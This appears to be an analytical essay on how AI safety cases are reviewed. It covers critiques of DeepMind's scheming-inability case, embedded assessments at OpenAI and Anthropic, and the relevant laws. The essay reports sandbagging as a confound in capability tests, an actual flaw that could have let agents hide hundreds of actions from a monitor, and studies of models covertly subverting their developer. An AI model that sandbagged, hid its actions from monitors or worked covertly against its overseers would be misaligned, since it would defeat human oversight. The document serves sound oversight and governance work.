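The top claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the paper's text is mostly about harm through scheming, which is much narrower. Barrett's team couldn't tell whether the claim covered mistakes, or a human misusing a model that was also scheming. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use at DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind's published documents didn't make clear whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or had meant it as research. A research paper may reasonably leave these questions open, but a company has to settle them before using a safety case to decide on a deployment.

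DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" either. In another paper, it said society should decide the threshold. Barrett's team thinks the developer has to state what its case covers, since nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. The team consulted New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale, then set its own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

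They then disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, which DeepMind had supported by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two software failures did great damage without anyone at the companies responsible having to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

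Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow its premise to deliberate harm, but it would then have to explain why a saboteur with access to the same update system would do less damage than someone who made a mistake. The CrowdStrike case seems enough to show that the premise, as DeepMind stated it, needs more support than the paper's short analogy with human employees.

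For the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence was if the claim was true than if it was false:

likelihood ratio = P(poor results | the model lacks the skill) / P(poor results | the model has the skill)

Suppose a model without the skill would do badly 95% of the time, and one with the skill 50% of the time, because it might sandbag or the tasks might not suit it. A bad result would then be 1.9 times as likely from a model without the skill, which would raise the probability that the model lacks it from 50% to only about 66%. These numbers are illustrative. The reviewers published no such figures because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they rated the results verbally, as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show the skills on DeepMind's tasks and weak support for the claim that it lacked them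 in deployment. The two members who did this work found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. It also expected the case to cover immediate successors for four months but named no measurable result that would end that period sooner. Barrett's team considers this a fundamental concern because the developer is meanwhile working to improve planning, theory of mind (a grasp of what others think) and situational awareness, all of which make a model more useful.

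One counter-case concerns human oversight, on which DeepMind's argument implicitly depends. AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can read, and may all make the same mistake at once. Another counter-case is that tests of the product can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. Barrett's team extends this criticism beyond DeepMind, arguing from experience in other industries that behavioural tests of a black box can't, on their own, give enough assurance for such a decision. If that is right, an inability argument alone can't justify a high-risk deployment, however well the developer runs the tests.

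Some of the gaps may exist only in what DeepMind published, since the reviewers say they had no access to any hazard analyses DeepMind might hold. Their many findings of non-compliance with the notation also matter less than the rest, because an author can break the notation's rules and still be right, and because Bloomfield helped devise the method they applied. A reviewer using a different method would still have good reason to raise the undefined harm and the CrowdStrike counterexample.

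### What to ask for

Barrett's team recommends that reviewers first obtain the purpose of the case, a definition of the harm, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, the hazard analysis and an expiry date. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks and the weakest parts of the case before reading the developer's. If a developer has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

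For the coding agent, the reviewer can turn this into a request for each module.

| Module | What to ask for | A reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Transcripts of the failed tries, and the date on which the testers set the threshold | The authors can't say how a skilled agent that hid its skill would have scored. |
| Containment | A list of connections taken from the running system, to compare with the map | The system has a connection that the map lacks. |
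| Monitor coverage | The total behind each percentage, and the names of the people who wrote the planted sessions | The monitor's builders also wrote its test. |
| Control evaluation | The results of every round, and the attacks that the judge refused to allow | The authors report only the last round. |
| Staged rollout | The most recent refusal at a gate, and the times from the last stopping drill | Nobody can name a result that would lead to a refusal. |

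If the developer doesn't provide the requested material, the reviewer should stop there. Barrett's team spent much of its time supplying what DeepMind hadn't published. They write that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing parts before doing anything else.

Time is the harder problem, because one round of review took three months and DeepMind expected its case to hold for four. A review that started on the day of publication would have finished with a month left, and the actual review came out almost a year after the case. Outside reviewers can keep up only if they begin while the developer is still writing the case. Modules help because a reviewer can examine the network design months before the model is ready to test.

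### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Barrett's team worked almost entirely from published documents, whereas embedded assessors work inside a developer with access to some of its internal code and data. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used devices that never left the building. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a potential way for Codex agents to act with all of their user's permissions. A reviewer with only a system card would have had little chance of finding either.

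OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They expected more transparency in the future.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may freely interview. |
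| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first phase covers one run, which is less than METR had proposed. |
| Transluce, a lab that studies AI behaviour | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | It has six weeks, and can't publish results about internal-only models. |
| Goodfire, a lab that studies the inner workings of models | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

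Apollo's team of six has four months to examine the four claims about subversion. One public report will cover the claim about training, and another will cover the claims about tests, internal use and detectability. Each report will also list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These terms are clearly better than the summer's because readers will at least know where something is missing, though they still have to take Apollo's word for conclusions whose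 evidence they can't see.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, gives reviewers more access. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR's staff get "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them but excluded certain categories, such as model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. With that exclusion, an assessor could still measure how well a monitor works on today's model but couldn't check whether the next model's design will move part of its reasoning out of readable text.

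### Objections on independence and publication

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but many researchers think the November terms fall far short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

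OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can ask the company for a statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

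The approved list still seems a serious weakness. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for outside assessment. A company that doesn't know where its blind spots are can't choose interviewees who know about them. The two employees who sent the emails about monitoring are the kind of people an assessor needs to meet, and they may not want the company to know about the meeting.

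In the autumn, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had pushed for more cooperation with outsiders. The company said in a statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it fired them for violating its policies on sensitive information, and it denied any link to safety concerns. The three dispute this and told The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but in either case employees now have a reason to be nervous about talking to an assessor. The invented company therefore gives all staff written permission, in advance, to discuss the safety case with its named reviewers.

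The assessors' ties to OpenAI raise a different objection. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for approving the individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases and for setting different terms for each group. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A safety case shouldn't count contract work as independent confirmation, even though such work can turn up real faults and may make OpenAI's models safer. Any assessor that hopes for another contract also has a reason to be gentle. The invented company reduces this incentive a little by paying the full fee before the findings arrive.

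Even generous access helps outside reviewers little if they don't have enough time to use it. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A safety case that cites an outside review should state how many days the reviewers had and how much of the material a person read.

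Mowshowitz's most important objection for a safety case is that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. Apollo may find that a monitor would detect subversion, but the case also depends on whether somebody answers the alert at night and whether a veto ever stops a run. Barrett's team asked for the same kind of evidence when it criticised reliance on product tests alone.

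### The law and the planned standards body

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose a good deal about safety but do not require a safety case. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. The framework has sections on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, model reports, and input from outside experts.

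California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, but not to present a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The European Code comes closer to requiring one, because its signatories must justify, in a report on each of their most capable models, why they consider the systemic risks acceptable. A good safety case would meet that requirement, though a looser document might too. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. A developer can decline to sign the Code but must then show another way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

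New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic harm as death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to a summary by Barrett's team. A developer could use this to supply the definition that Barrett's team found missing from DeepMind's claim. It would not cover the coding agent's ordinary incidents, which cost around a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold.

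OpenAI also connects its November assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a blog post that ITPro quotes, the company says that under the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

The developers themselves may produce common terms for reviews sooner. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also called that month for international standards, which it said could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

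The new body could settle what a reviewer receives, what a developer may redact and who picks the employees for interviews. OpenAI could no longer point to a lack of standards when critics object to its terms. But the three founders would set the conditions of their own reviews. They would need to give outside reviewers real influence over those conditions, or choosing interviewees from an approved list could become the industry standard.
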